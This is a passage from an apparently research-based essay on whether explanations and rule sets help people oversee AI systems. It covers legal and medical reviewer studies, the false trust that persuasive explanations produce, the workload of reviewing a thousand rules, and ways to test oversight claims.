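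The clearest benefit is in law. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for courts that decide debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. As in Rulemapping, the system splits the law into separate requirements. A language model assesses whether the case file meets each requirement and quotes the passages it relies on. Ordinary software then checks that each quotation appears in the file.

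Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students in this kind of review and provided the assistant for half of the reviews. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. The published detection rates imply that they found 75 of 89 defects, while students without it found 67. They also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

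No group saw the recommendations without the quotations, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of readable reasons from the benefit of good advice. The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement. Still, the quotations may plausibly have helped by making the advice easier to check. A student who wants to know when the debtor last paid has to search a file of about 55 pages, but with a quotation and a page number she can check the answer in seconds. The largest gains in accuracy came on requirements of this kind.

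A concept such as "time pressure" in an email is harder to check, because two careful readers may disagree about whether it is there. A formula for apartment prices is harder still, because nothing in the apartment shows whether $350,000 is the right value for a bathroom. An explanation seems most useful when it points to evidence that the reader can check faster than they could solve the problem from scratch.

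Expertise can also help. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when the AI highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. But in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, an AI's predictions made clinicians' estimates more accurate, while adding explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on or trusted the AI.

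### Convincing reasons

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more a language model's explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. A good explanation should sound convincing only when the answer is right. People gave the highest helpfulness ratings to explanations that were written after the answer and independently of how the model had reached it.

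Rules may mislead people less than some other kinds of explanation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment in which people over-relied on a confident but wrong AI more often when its explanations used examples than when they used rules. Rules may not have the same advantage over giving no explanation.

People also judge their own understanding poorly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions from explanations that were between 55% and 100% correct. Some predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one the AI had used. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct.

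### Ten rules and a thousand

Most of these experiments showed people a handful of concepts or numbers, but a working system may have hundreds of rules. Marra and colleagues write that hybrids are typically interpretable by design when the complexity of their symbolic reasoning is limited. One such limit is how much people can review.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied what makes small rule sets hard to use. They invented rules about the meals and medicines of aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. People had to predict a recommendation, verify one, or say whether it would change if one fact changed. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report on this research, found that extra lines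 also slowed people considerably. So combining several conditions into a named chunk such as hazard-1 shortens a rule, but the reviewer then has to learn what the name means.

Nobody in these experiments had to review 1,000 rules, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of the work. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge a rule by itself and 10 seconds to decide whether two rules conflict:

| Task | 10 rules | 1,000 rules |
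|---|---|---|
| Judge each rule | 5 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| Number of pairs | 45 | 499,500 |
| Check every pair | 7.5 minutes | 1,388 hours |
| Number of groups of three | 120 | About 166 million |

Checking every pair among 1,000 rules would take about 35 working weeks. Software can skip pairs that never apply together or that recommend the same action. If 1% of the pairs remain, checking those 5,000 or so would take about 14 hours. A person still has to decide which rule in each pair should take precedence, and may have to start again when the system learns new rules.

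The reviewer will also make mistakes. Suppose 1% of the rules are faulty, and she spots a faulty rule 90% of the time but also objects to 2% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 rules, she would find about nine of the ten faulty ones and raise about 20 false alarms. She would have a 35% chance of finding all ten.

Longer rules overlap less, but each one covers fewer situations, so there are more rules to read. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,024 possible situations. A rule with three conditions covers 128 of them, so eight such rules could cover everything, with 24 conditions to check. A rule with eight conditions covers only four, so full coverage takes at least 256 rules and 2,048 conditions. Longer rules can also seem better than they are. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports that people found longer rules no less plausible than short ones,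 and more plausible on two datasets.

A fixed order settles conflicts between rules, because the first rule that matches decides. But then rule 1,000 applies only if the first 999 do not, so nobody can understand it without reading the others. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites a study in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than an ordered list.

A single decision can be easy to follow even in a very large system. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that a decision tree has as many rules as end points, but deciding one case takes no more tests than the tree's depth. A balanced tree with 1,024 rules is only ten tests deep. A designer could therefore give a short, clear reason for any decision even if no one had ever reviewed the rules as a whole.

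### Testing a claim about oversight

To show that a hybrid is easier to oversee, a designer would have to test it with the people who will supervise it. One group should see the system's outputs with the rules, and another should see the same outputs without them. A third group should work without the system, because, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues, an explanation can only add what people could not work out for themselves.

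The designer should score the system's wrong answers separately. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. When supervisors can't see its rules, they accept 85% of its right answers and catch 60% of its wrong ones, so they are right in 80% of cases. When they can see the rules, they accept 95% and catch 40%. Their overall accuracy rises to 84%, but the share of wrong answers they miss rises from 40% to 60%.

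This takes more data than many studies collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one in the email study, from 55% to 68%, a study would need about 220 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group. The 12 clinicians in the study by Furby and colleagues made about 36 such judgments in total.

Some reviewers should also receive false explanations without knowing it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases by shuffling the reasons given for an insulin dose. Reviewers who accept shuffled reasons as readily as real ones are not checking them. If a hybrid's rules have low fidelity to its network, even the real explanations may be false.

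How well people review the rule set needs to be tested separately. The designer could plant faulty rules in a set of realistic size, give reviewers the time they would have at work, and count the faults they find and the sound rules they damage. The repaired system would then have to be run to check its behavior, because a network that has learned the same fault may still produce the same errors.

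Errors should also be about as rare in the test as they will be in use. In the studies of emails, sparrows and skin lesions by Bogani, Furby and their colleagues, the model was wrong in 20% to 30% of cases. If a deployed system errs once in 1,000 decisions and a supervisor reviews 200 a day, she will go about five days between errors, and may have stopped reading the rules by the time the next one appears.
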